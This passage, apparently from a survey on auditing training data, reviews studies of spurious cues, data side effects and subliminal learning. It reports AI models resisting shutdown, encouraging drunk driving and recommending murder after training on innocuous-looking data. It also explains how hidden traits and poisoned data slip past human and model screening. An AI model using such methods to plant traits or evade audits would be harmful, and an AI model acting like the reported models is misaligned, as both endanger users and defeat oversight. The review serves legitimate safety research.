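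*TCAV*, short for testing with concept activation vectors, scores a concept that the user supplies, so it can confirm a cue only if the user already suspects it. To test whether a model responds to a hospital tag, the user collects images that contain one. The program finds the direction in the model's internal activity that best separates these images from others, and then measures how much the score for a class rises along that direction.

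### Explanations with and without a warning

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested all three families on models with known faults. They altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital's text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. A model counted as faulty if adding the same signal to images from other classes switched its prediction to the altered class more than 85% of the time. They used X-rays of hands and knees, mainly to score the tools automatically without human judges, and photographs of dogs. The people in the study assessed a dog-breed classifier.

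About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues explicitly warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the output of SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, or, as a control, only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The table shows the median ratings.

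| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group conclusively rejected the faulty model, and only when given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools is effective when the user doesn't know what to look for.

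Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave the faulty model a 3, one point below the sound model, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations appear to have raised some doubt, but a 3 is neutral and unlikely to stop a release. Influence functions did worse, as participants who saw them gave every model a 3, sound or faulty. The warning alone did not help either, since warned participants who saw only predictions preferred the faulty model.

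It is also unclear how far the result applies to specialists. Only 51 of the 200 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. But anyone can recognise a dog, so a lack of subject knowledge can't explain the failures as it might with X-rays.

The study had no group that looked through the training images. Someone who browsed them breed by breed would probably have quickly noticed a text tag or a set of stripes on every picture of one breed, since each is a single-example cue. The blurred background would have been harder to notice. Looking at the data might therefore give the user a suspicion to test, which the tools did not. The advice from Adebayo and colleagues also requires a suspicion. They say that to confirm a model relies on a visible signal, the user should run the tool on inputs that contain the suspected signal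 and on the class it may indicate.

### Highlighting words in influential training examples

Influence functions identify whole documents without showing what made them influential. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a remedy called training-feature attribution. The method finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, calculates how that influence would change with each word in them, and highlights the words with the largest effect. Suppose a model wrongly flags the friendly message "yo! that's sick" as toxic. The method might retrieve the training example "shut up!" and highlight the exclamation mark. A program can also count which words the method highlights most often across many examples.

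When the researchers looked for unknown artifacts themselves, they missed a cue while reading examples that a tool had selected, then found it by counting highlighted words. They were examining a model that classified tweets as hateful, offensive or harmless. They read the training tweets that most influenced its mistakes and noticed nothing unusual. When a program counted the highlighted words, the list included "@", "!", "you" and "is". Hiding the exclamation marks changed 7.6% of the predictions for tweets that contained them, compared with 1.8% for hiding a random word.

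Reading did reveal a cue in a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that when the model got a question such as "Is X the same as Y?" wrong, the most influential training examples tended to have the same form. They checked by rewording the questions as "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the model's answers changed. The pattern was easy to recognise once the tool had grouped the matching questions.

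They also ran a user study with nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning. The data were film reviews, which a model had to classify as positive or negative. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted three kinds of cue in the training reviews:

- They inserted one of six adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "bizarre", into positive reviews.
- They replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common first names.
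- They left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

Each student did three tasks, each with a different tool and a different kind of cue. In each task, they saw explanations for ten reviews the model had misclassified and could type their own text to see how the model responded. They then named the words they thought were the artifacts.

| Tool | Correctly identified artifacts | Queries to the model | Minutes spent |
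|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlighted words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who received whole training reviews gave up early. This condition was the closest to manual inspection, so the result is discouraging, particularly because the students knew that the artifacts were single words tied to sentiment. A reader in a real audit wouldn't know that. But the students worked from ten test cases and their influential reviews, which is different from inspecting a labelled sample of the training data, and no group did that. The difference between the two better tools is also uncertain, because there were only nine people and those who used the combined method spent more time and queried the model more.

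The study left out word counts because it aimed to explain particular mistakes, but for a training-data audit they are the most important missing comparison. The adjectives originally appeared in about 100 reviews each, equally often in positive and negative ones. If half of the 5,000 training reviews were positive and nearly all of those received an adjective, each adjective would have appeared in about 400 more positive reviews. About 90% of the reviews containing it would then be positive, giving a z-statistic of about 18. A simple program that ranked words by this statistic would have put all six adjectives near the top of its list. The students, who had a trained model and an explanation tool, found fewer than half of the planted artifacts.

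### Grouping texts by how they were made

Developers sometimes enlarge a dataset by automatically altering existing examples while keeping their labels, which may no longer fit. For example, deleting words from "ends up being surprisingly dull" can produce "up being surprising", which still carries the label "negative". Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking*, built a tool called Inspector to help people find such cases. It groups texts by the transformation that produced them or by linguistic features such as negation. It also displays scores for grammar, fluency and label quality, along with the label a large language model would choose. A user who has checked a few texts in a group can accept the whole group at once.

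Fifteen computer science students, most of them doctoral students, each used the full tool on one dataset and a basic version on another. They had up to 20 minutes per dataset to find texts with correct labels. Of 613 altered film reviews, they identified an average of 277 with the full tool and 82 with the basic version. Of 763 altered tweets from a hate-speech dataset, the averages were 259 and 63.

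The full tool made users three to four times faster, but not significantly more or less accurate. Their accuracy was 85.3% on the reviews, compared with 88% for the basic tool, and 90.0% on the tweets, compared with 89.1%. If those rates apply to the texts that users accepted, a user of the full tool let through about 40 mislabelled reviews, compared with about 10 for the basic tool. The larger selections were still useful on the tweets, where deliberately altered text fooled models trained on the users' selections 34% of the time, compared with 50% for models trained on a random selection. On the reviews the difference was negligible, at 59% compared with 61%.

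The experiment tested the whole tool at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from grouping. The students rated grouping by transformation as the most useful feature, at 4.5 out of 7. The quality scores and the language model's suggestions each got 4.3. Grouping by linguistic feature got only 1.9, partly because students couldn't see how the features related to the labels. No single feature helped everyone, and Kang and colleagues conclude that none removes the need for human inspection. Two students ignored the groups and tried to read the texts individually. One did so "in order to give an unbiased opinion".

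The success of grouping by transformation fits the earlier argument for reading by source. A faulty procedure tends to damage many examples in the same way, and a person who sees them together can judge the procedure instead of each example. This only works if someone has recorded how each text was produced, which is easy for synthetic data and often impossible for text from the web. The students' task was also simpler than a search for unintended cues, since they could tell from the text whether a label was wrong. Someone looking for unintended cues must also predict what a model will learn from examples that may all be correct. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tested this skill directly on 25 machine-learning researchers.

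## Experiments in which people predict what a dataset will teach

Predicting what a model will learn is a particular problem in post-training, which uses example dialogues, preferences and rewards to turn a language model into an assistant. Post-training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. Such a change is a *side effect* of the training data. For example, after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic traced dishonesty in the model to business-skills data.

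In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Yaowen Ye and three colleagues at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how well experts foresee the side effects of training data. The test material came from an automated search that produced small sets of questions and answers and trained a small language model on each. The search favoured sets that made a chosen behaviour more frequent while looking ordinary to other language models. The eight target behaviours included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drunk driving and answering as if it were the nineteenth century.

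In one of these datasets, people ask how to get two dinners out of a rotisserie chicken, what to use in place of cumin, and how to teach a child to carry the one. The assistant gives cheerful, sensible answers. After training on 150 such rows, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home". Of its 80 test answers, 27 showed at least a trace of this behaviour. Three language models read the whole dataset and chose from the list of eight behaviours, but none picked drunk driving.

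### What the experts predicted

Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, most of them at doctoral level or above. Each researcher read nine datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. One of the nine was an attention check whose rows plainly showed a behaviour. Four researchers failed it, and the other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets.

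Participants saw ten rows of each dataset and could open the rest, search them and take notes. The list of behaviours appeared after 45 seconds. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and looked beyond the first ten rows in only 35% of trials. The table compares their accuracy with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, under two scoring methods.

| What counts as correct | Participants | GPT-5.6 Sol | Random guessing |
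|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset induces | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| Only the target behaviour | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

The researchers had planned to use the stricter score, but after the study they found that many datasets induced several behaviours, so a participant could name a real side effect and still be marked wrong. They trained two more models on each of the 64 datasets and tested them for all eight behaviours. They then also accepted a behaviour as a correct answer if both models passed the test for it. Every dataset induced at least one behaviour besides its target, and about half of all possible answers became correct.

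The broader score has a different fault, because one answer, that training makes the model more likely to resist shutdown, is correct for 43 of the 64 datasets. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading any of the data, would have scored at least 67% and beaten the participants. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from this. It named the target in 110 of its 192 predictions. In 64 of the other 82, it answered that the model would resist shutdown, and 44 of those answers were correct. Without those 44, its score would drop to about 64%. The participants' extra correct answers were spread over seven behaviours.

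It's also doubtful that the content of the data causes the resistance to shutdown. Ye and colleagues suspect that training makes the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown instead of reciting a disclaimer. They later found that ordinary post-training data pushed some behaviours past their threshold, and they raised the threshold for an expanded release of the collection. The target-only score is therefore probably the fairer comparison, and the model's lead is larger on that score, with 45 points above chance compared with the participants' 8.

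The participants beat chance by 8 points on one score and 13 on the other, with an uncertainty of about 7 points either way, so the skill is probably real but small. GPT-5.6 Sol had more information, because the model auditors received every row and a warning that the signal might be subliminal. A feature present in one row in twenty would be missing from a participant's first ten rows about 60% of the time. The experiment therefore compares quick human reading with complete machine reading, which is realistic but doesn't isolate a difference in judgement.

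Participants' accuracy rose with their stated confidence, and they most often described their answers as educated guesses, so they had a fair sense of how little they knew. This is somewhat reassuring, because people who know they are guessing have a reason to ask for a test. They did best on datasets whose target all three model auditors had identified, at 24 points above chance, and worst on those that all three had got wrong, at 5 points. Reading seems to help most with data that already looks odd, since participants scored 22 points above chance on the least natural-looking datasets and 7 points above on the most natural-looking.

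### How far the result reaches

Ye and colleagues chose equal numbers of datasets at each level of difficulty for the model auditors, so the averages do not estimate how often an expert would foresee a side effect in ordinary data. The list of eight behaviours also made the task easier than a real audit, in which nobody supplies the possible answers. The researchers did not give people an open-ended version, but they tried one on the language model Claude Opus 4.8, which could name four possible side effects for each dataset. It fully described the target for 19% of the collection and missed it completely for another 19%.

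The datasets were synthetic and much smaller than those used in real post-training, and many of the effects were weak. One dataset was included because 3 of 96 test answers contained some trace of a threat. Some effects were also unstable. When the researchers trained new models on 540 datasets from the expanded release, 66% passed the test for their target behaviour again. The rest may have had no reliable effect for a reader to predict.

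Side effects also depend partly on the model. Of the datasets whose target every auditor identified, 84% had the same effect on five other models, which came from two families and ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters. The figure was 53% for datasets whose target every auditor missed. Someone who reads the rows without knowing which model will be trained on them may therefore lack the information to predict the most surprising effects.

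### Plain rows with an unexpected effect

Some side effects come from data whose content is easy to understand. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training a language model on insecure code can make it behave harmfully on subjects unrelated to code. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues found that training on outdated bird names can lead a model to act as if it were in the nineteenth century.

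A programmer can recognise insecure code from a single row. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the assistant writes a function that copies a file and then lets every user of the computer modify the copy. A programmer would notice the flaw and could correctly predict that the model will write insecure code, yet fail to predict what else it will do. The programmer has then noticed the pattern without foreseeing its effect, which are two of the four tasks in the first section.

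One proposed explanation is the persona selection model, described in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026). In this account, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and post-training selects one of them to be the assistant. Insecure code in the training data is evidence that the assistant is the sort of character who would write it, and such a character may also behave badly elsewhere. This suggests that people inspecting a dataset could ask what kind of person would have written its answers, though the question is easier to answer in hindsight. For example, the cheerful cook in the drunk-driving dataset could be reckless or simply friendly.

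Ye and colleagues note that other researchers attribute side effects to ordinary learning from the data or to the geometry of a model's internal representations. Each theory implies a different way to predict side effects, but there have been too few known cases to compare the predictions.

Removing insecure code on sight, as a reader who knows about emergent misalignment might, would not always target the right rows. Wang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-14B on secure code and, separately, on insecure code, then tried to provoke unsafe answers with 200 attack prompts. The model gave unsafe answers 40.8% of the time before training, 45.4% after the insecure code and 47.9% after the secure code. This test measures resistance to attacks, so it does not refute the original finding about broad misalignment, but it does show that a visible fault in the rows need not be the cause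 of a change in safety.

### Subliminal learning

In other cases the rows contain nothing that a reader could recognise as a fault. Cloud, Le and colleagues described *subliminal learning* in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in April 2026. The basic experiment involves two copies of one language model, a teacher and a student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual steps:

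1. The experimenter instructs the teacher to love an animal, and asks it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The student trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
4. The experimenter asks the student about its favourite animal.

According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, student models chose owls more than 60% of the time when trained by a teacher model that favored owls, compared with 12% when the teacher was neutral. Wang and colleagues give an example of such data, in which the numbers show no visible sign of the model's preference. Asked to extend the list 195, 323, 338, a neutral model continued with 355, 374, 393, while a model told to love pandas continued with 343, 358, 373.

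Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider favourite animals and trees simplistic traits and want more complex ones studied further. The effect also extended beyond preferences. Live Science describes a student model that recommended murder in response to a complaint about a husband, although its training data contained no reference to violence. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where training data came from as well as how a model behaves. For this kind of data, an inspector may learn more from a record of which model wrote the rows than from the rows themselves.

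### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), the theorem shows that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

A simplified version shows why. Let both models start from parameters θ₀, and let the teacher's parameters be θ₀ + d, where d is the small change that makes it love owls. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by approximately Jd. Here J is a matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. Suppose that the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between the outputs. Its parameters then change by ηJᵀJd, and the overlap between this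 change and d is

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction unless Jd is zero, and it never moves away. The input doesn't have to mention owls, because it affects only J. The two models must start from the same parameters, because otherwise their outputs would also differ for reasons unrelated to d.

The theorem covers a single step and does not guarantee that the movement will be large enough to change a preference. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed the process over many steps in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The student imitated only auxiliary outputs of its teacher, yet it learned to classify digits with 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. On 78% of the steps, the direction that imitated the teacher also improved digit recognition. The overlap averaged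 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. In that experiment, this small but persistent overlap was enough to teach the student a skill that its training data did not appear to contain.

### Whether anyone can read the signal

Amram reports that Cloud and colleagues asked a language model to tell such datasets apart and that it could not meaningfully do so. Amram then tried another approach, using a *base model*, one that has not been through post-training. The method compares how probable the base model finds a list of numbers x after two different descriptions of its author:

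Λ(x) = log P(x | an assistant that loves owls) − log P(x | an assistant that loves trains).

A positive value suggests that a list came from the owl-loving model. Amram measured success by the chance that a list from the owl-loving model scores higher than one from the train-loving model, so guessing would score 0.5. The result was 0.62 for single lists and rose to 0.96 when Amram added up the values for 30 lists. Two language models that judged the same lists by reading them reached only 0.68 and 0.61, and the weaker of the two had written the lists.

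The method also worked on ordinary prose. Amram told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully, then filtered out every answer that seemed harmful or unusual. Given 30 of the remaining answers, the base model could distinguish this model from one without the instruction, with a score of 0.94. The models that read the answers did no better than guessing. However, the method requires someone to suggest the right hypothesis. It was also weaker at distinguishing an author that loved owls from one with no special instruction, scoring 0.70 on number lists.

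The signal in the numbers is therefore faint in one row and strong across 30, like an aggregate cue, but simple counting may not be enough to interpret it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tested how much of the signal lies in how often each number occurs. They took lists written by an unbiased model and replaced each number with a random draw that matched the biased teacher's frequencies. Students trained on these lists acquired 40% to 92% of the original change in preference in small Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in a second family of models.

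A program that compared number frequencies could therefore flag some of these datasets as unusual, but a human inspector could not tell from its list of overused numbers that the model will come to prefer elephants. The result also may not hold for larger assistants. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the numbers within the answers destroyed the signal, even though it left their overall frequencies unchanged.

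Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, put the hidden preference into words without a list of hypotheses. Their program inserts a block of adjustable numerical values where a model's instructions normally go, and tunes them to maximize the probability the model assigns to the dataset. It then prompts the model to describe the block in words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In 20 runs on data from four teacher models, each with a preference for one animal, it named the right animal 18 times. A competing method, in which a language model saw examples from the dataset and proposed instructions that might explain them, failed in all 20 runs.

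The conditions were favourable, since one instructed teacher had written every row and the program used the same underlying model. Even so, the results suggest that people who read the rows are using a poor method on a hard problem. The data contain the information, but the successful programs extracted it using a model's probabilities. No human readers took part in these comparisons, though it is hard to see what a person could use in a list of numbers.

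### Why the same rows can have different effects

An inspector who could decode the numbers would still need to know how the developer planned to use them. In the original experiments, subliminal learning depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Tang and colleagues found that it can also occur between models with different starting parameters, training texts, sizes and designs, but usually much more weakly. In Pythia, 97% of students that shared a model with their teacher developed a stronger preference than any student in the control group. The median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in starting parameters and the order of training data, 19% of students exceeded the controls, by a median of 0.8 points.

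The effect also depends on training settings. Developers often use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues varied the rank, which determines how many parameters are added. A preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also varied with the instructions placed before the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the standard instructions used in training, but in 13% with no instructions.

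One group concludes that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, but Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia while training all the parameters. The two groups used very different models, with about 7 billion and 160 million parameters respectively, so both observations may be correct. The effect seems fragile, but not just a product of one training method.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The preference also failed to transfer for animals where the shift had little effect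 on the model's stated preferences. Different models represent concepts in different directions, which would explain why preferences transfer only weakly between them. A person can't see any of this in the rows and would have to study the model as well.

Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that such accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. Deliberately altered data can also survive data-level screening, according to work that Ye and colleagues cite.

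### Forecasting effects without training

A reliable forecast would let developers catch a side effect before they paid for the full training run. Ye and colleagues mention one approach that trains specialised models to make the forecast, which Chen, Lee and colleagues describe in *Alignment forecasting* (September 2026). Wang and colleagues instead use the model that the developer intends to train. They call the task Data2Behavior, and their method works in three steps:

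1. Run each training row through the untrained model and record its *hidden state*, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, at the last token in each layer.
2. Average these over all n rows, which gives h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ for each layer.
3. Ask the model test questions while adding a multiple of this average to its internal state, so that a becomes a + αh, and count how often the behaviour appears.

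The idea is that the average contains a weak trace of whatever the rows have in common, and that adding the average to the model imitates the effect of training. On Qwen3-14B, the method took about 450 seconds, while training took 1,700 to 2,500 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested it on datasets that give a model a hidden preference for pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. The panda dataset consisted of numbers, while the others contained ordinary requests and short answers, such as a request for a rhyme scheme followed by "AAB". The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject when asked about its favourites.

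| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method got the direction right but did not predict that the model would name him almost every time. For New York City, it forecast a small rise, but the preference nearly vanished. Training on ordinary data without a hidden preference had much the same effect, reducing the preference for New York City to 0.8%. The drop therefore came mainly from something about the training that the averaged hidden states did not capture.

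The scaling value α makes the successes harder to judge. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result", which they explain in an appendix came from the largest value at which the model still wrote coherently. If they had instead chosen the value that best matched the outcome, the method would not be a forecast, because a developer would have to train the model first to choose α.

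Their safety tests are consistent with that rule. For one harmless-looking set of instructions, they used α = 2 and forecast 52.1% unsafe answers; the actual rate after training was 44.9%. Setting α to 1 would have given a closer forecast of 46.9%. At α = 3, the forecast fell to 1.1% as the model began to produce nonsense. But a rule based on finding the strongest expression of a preference is poorly suited to predicting that the preference will weaken, which may have contributed to the error on New York City. The biased datasets also contained only biased rows, and the researchers expect mixtures with normal data to be harder to forecast.

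For comparison, they searched the rows for keywords and asked the language model GPT-4o to look for hidden signals. Neither method found anything, even though GPT-4o's prompt explained subliminal learning and named the preference to look for. But the prompt asked GPT-4o to score each answer, which gave it little chance to notice a pattern spread across many of them.

Wang and colleagues also state that human annotators cannot reliably identify these risks, but report no experiment that tests this. People in their study helped to screen the biased data for visible references to its subject, but did not try to predict what a model would learn from it. Their claim is plausible, especially for the number lists, but the direct evidence on human forecasts comes from the 21 researchers in the study by Ye and colleagues, who read a different kind of data and did slightly better than chance.

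## Tests of automated auditors on known cues

People have done poorly in the experiments so far, but this counts against manual inspection only if programs do better. The easiest way to find out is to test a program on a cue that researchers planted or that someone had already found. The important measures are the hit rate, which is the share of known cues that a tool finds, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of its reports that are wrong. Few studies report both. The table shows what each general-purpose tool needs and what work it leaves to a person.

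| Tool | What it needs | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap clustering | A trained classifier and images of one class | Whether a highlighted feature belongs to the object |
| Image ranking | A trained model, images with known contents, and candidate cues | Whether a cue is part of what defines the class |
| Slice discovery | A trained classifier and labelled images | What a group of errors has in common, and why the model makes them |
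| Text comparison | One or two collections of text | Whether a difference or correlation matters |
| GRASP | A trial fine-tuning run | What the pattern it finds represents |

### Clustering heatmaps

A person who studies heatmaps one at a time soon runs out of patience. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore proposed sorting them first. Their method, SpRAy, works in four steps:

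1. For each image of a class, divide the classifier's score among the pixels. The calculation runs backwards through the network, and each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j.
2. Shrink the resulting heatmaps to one small size.
3. Cluster the heatmaps by similarity.
4. Use the gaps between the eigenvalues from the clustering to find well-separated groups, and show these to a person.

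The known cue was a source tag, a line of text crediting the picture's origin. It appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One classifier relied on the tag so heavily that when the researchers pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. SpRAy divided the horse heatmaps into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other surroundings, and two on the tag, with one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

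The tag is a single-example cue, and anyone who looked at 14 random horse pictures had a 95% chance of seeing it. Yet it went unnoticed until heatmaps highlighted the corner of the picture. People who saw the tag had no reason to connect it with horses.

SpRAy also found a cue that nobody had suspected. A neural network needed square images, so a program padded the borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. Someone inspecting the original photographs could not have found it, because the padding was not in them. These two finds are impressive, but they don't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

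*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) extended heatmaps to models trained without labels. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. These models have no class score to explain, so the method explains why a model represents two images as similar. It divides the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image. For pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, much of the similarity came from text printed on both. The researchers could see this without knowing which hospital or collection had supplied the images.

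They also examined CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and found that it compared pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When they added the logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other networks relied on the truck itself, so an inspector who found the logo would have had reason to worry only about CLIP.

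Another of their examples involved a cue that people would struggle to see. A program that looked for manufacturing defects relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better image-resizing method, which smooths such detail, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%.

A tool that flags too much can leave a person with nearly as much work as before. *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (Dammu and Shah, 2023) compares two heatmaps for each image, one showing what drove the classifier's prediction and the other showing the features that a second model associated with reliable predictions. The program flagged images where the two differed greatly, which were about 35% to 40% of the images in each of three test sets. Many flags repeated the same few associations, such as a tennis court with the class "racquet",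 so a person could dismiss or confirm them in batches. Dammu and Shah did not measure how many flags people would confirm, leaving that to future work. They also warn that the second model may treat a cue as reliable if the dataset contains no counter-examples.

### Ranking images by a suspected cue

Another way to expose a cue is to sort the images of a class by how strongly they show it. If a model does well at the top of the list and badly at the bottom, it probably relies on the cue. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, took their candidate cues from a network trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to images, because the features such a network learns are easier for people to interpret. For each class, a program selected the five features that contributed most to the network's score. People looked at the five images that activated each feature most strongly,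 along with heatmaps, and marked the feature as core or spurious. An image's spuriosity is the average of its standardised activations:

spuriosity(x) = (1/|S|) Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here S is the set of features marked as spurious for the class, rᵢ(x) is how strongly image x activates feature i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class.

The method recovered the known cue in Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background predicts the type of bird. In a dataset of celebrity faces where the known cue for hair colour was gender, it revealed a link with skin colour that the researchers believe nobody had reported. They then applied it to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and people marked 630 of 5,000 class–feature pairs as spurious. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class, as with one that responded to flowers,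 which are core for a daisy but spurious for a monarch butterfly.

For 95.3% of the pairs, the heatmaps highlighted the same cue on other images that strongly activated the feature. This shows that the ranking is consistent, but it isn't a hit rate. People found no spurious feature for 643 of the 1,000 classes, but five features per class are too few to conclude that those classes have no cues.

Wang and colleagues also compared 89 models, found that they tended to be biased on the same classes, and concluded that training data influences such biases far more than the training method does. That is encouraging for data inspection, but the model still matters, because the three networks differed on the garbage trucks.

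Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, removed the human annotator and adapted the idea to multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. To test how a model recognises fire hydrants, for example, the program does the following:

1. It asks GPT-4 for objects and backgrounds that often appear with fire hydrants, then filters out unsuitable suggestions.
2. An object detector scores every hydrant picture for each suggestion, such as a road.
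3. The program asks the model whether it sees a hydrant in the K pictures with the highest scores and the K with the lowest.
4. It subtracts the second accuracy from the first, and reports the suggestion with the largest gap.

Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. Running the same procedure on pictures without hydrants shows whether a road makes the model report one anyway. Llama 3.2 was seven times as likely to report a nonexistent hydrant in a street scene as in a random picture.

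The detector's results on whether a cue was present matched human annotators' labels in 93% of sampled cases on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and in 90% on ImageNet. The gaps stayed similar when the researchers replaced the detector's results with human labels. Choosing the largest of up to 32 gaps will somewhat exaggerate its size, but a comparison with a random baseline suggested that the effects were real.

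These checks show that SpurLens measures the cues on its list well, but they don't show that the list is complete. Hosseini and colleagues say they favour precision over recall. GPT-4 would probably suggest a saddle or a fence as a cue for horses, but not a source tag. The filters also remove suggestions that the detector can't locate, such as sunlight. The method is therefore better at finding correlations that exist in the world than accidents of data collection, which are often what a developer most wants to find.

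### Grouping a model's errors

Slice discovery starts from a model's mistakes and looks for slices, which are groups of similar examples on which the model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that represents each image using a network that places pictures and text in a shared space. It then groups images that are close together in this space and have similar true and predicted labels. To name a group, the tool subtracts the class's average representation from the group's, then picks the phrase that best matches the result from thousands of prepared phrases.

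Researchers tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a model and a dataset, each with a known weak spot. The data included photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases the researchers created a correlation between the label and another feature, and in others they made a subgroup rare or mislabelled some of it. Domino found 36% of the weak spots, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its first-choice phrase for the weak spot was the right name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weak spot.

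The much simpler method of sorting images by true and predicted label worked better than Domino's grouping step for weak spots caused by a correlation, the kind most relevant to unintended cues. If a classifier uses the sky to detect birds, many of its false positives will be skies without birds, so a person who looks through them may not need a clustering algorithm. But both methods depend on the model making such errors, and it can't make them if every sky in the test data contains a bird.

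Domino's descriptions are optional, and people usually have to work out what the images in a slice share. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this on errors that nobody had planted. Fifteen computer science students saw sets of 20 photographs and described where they thought an object-recognition model failed. The sets came from Domino, a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or a random selection of the model's errors. The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 points below its accuracy for that object overall.

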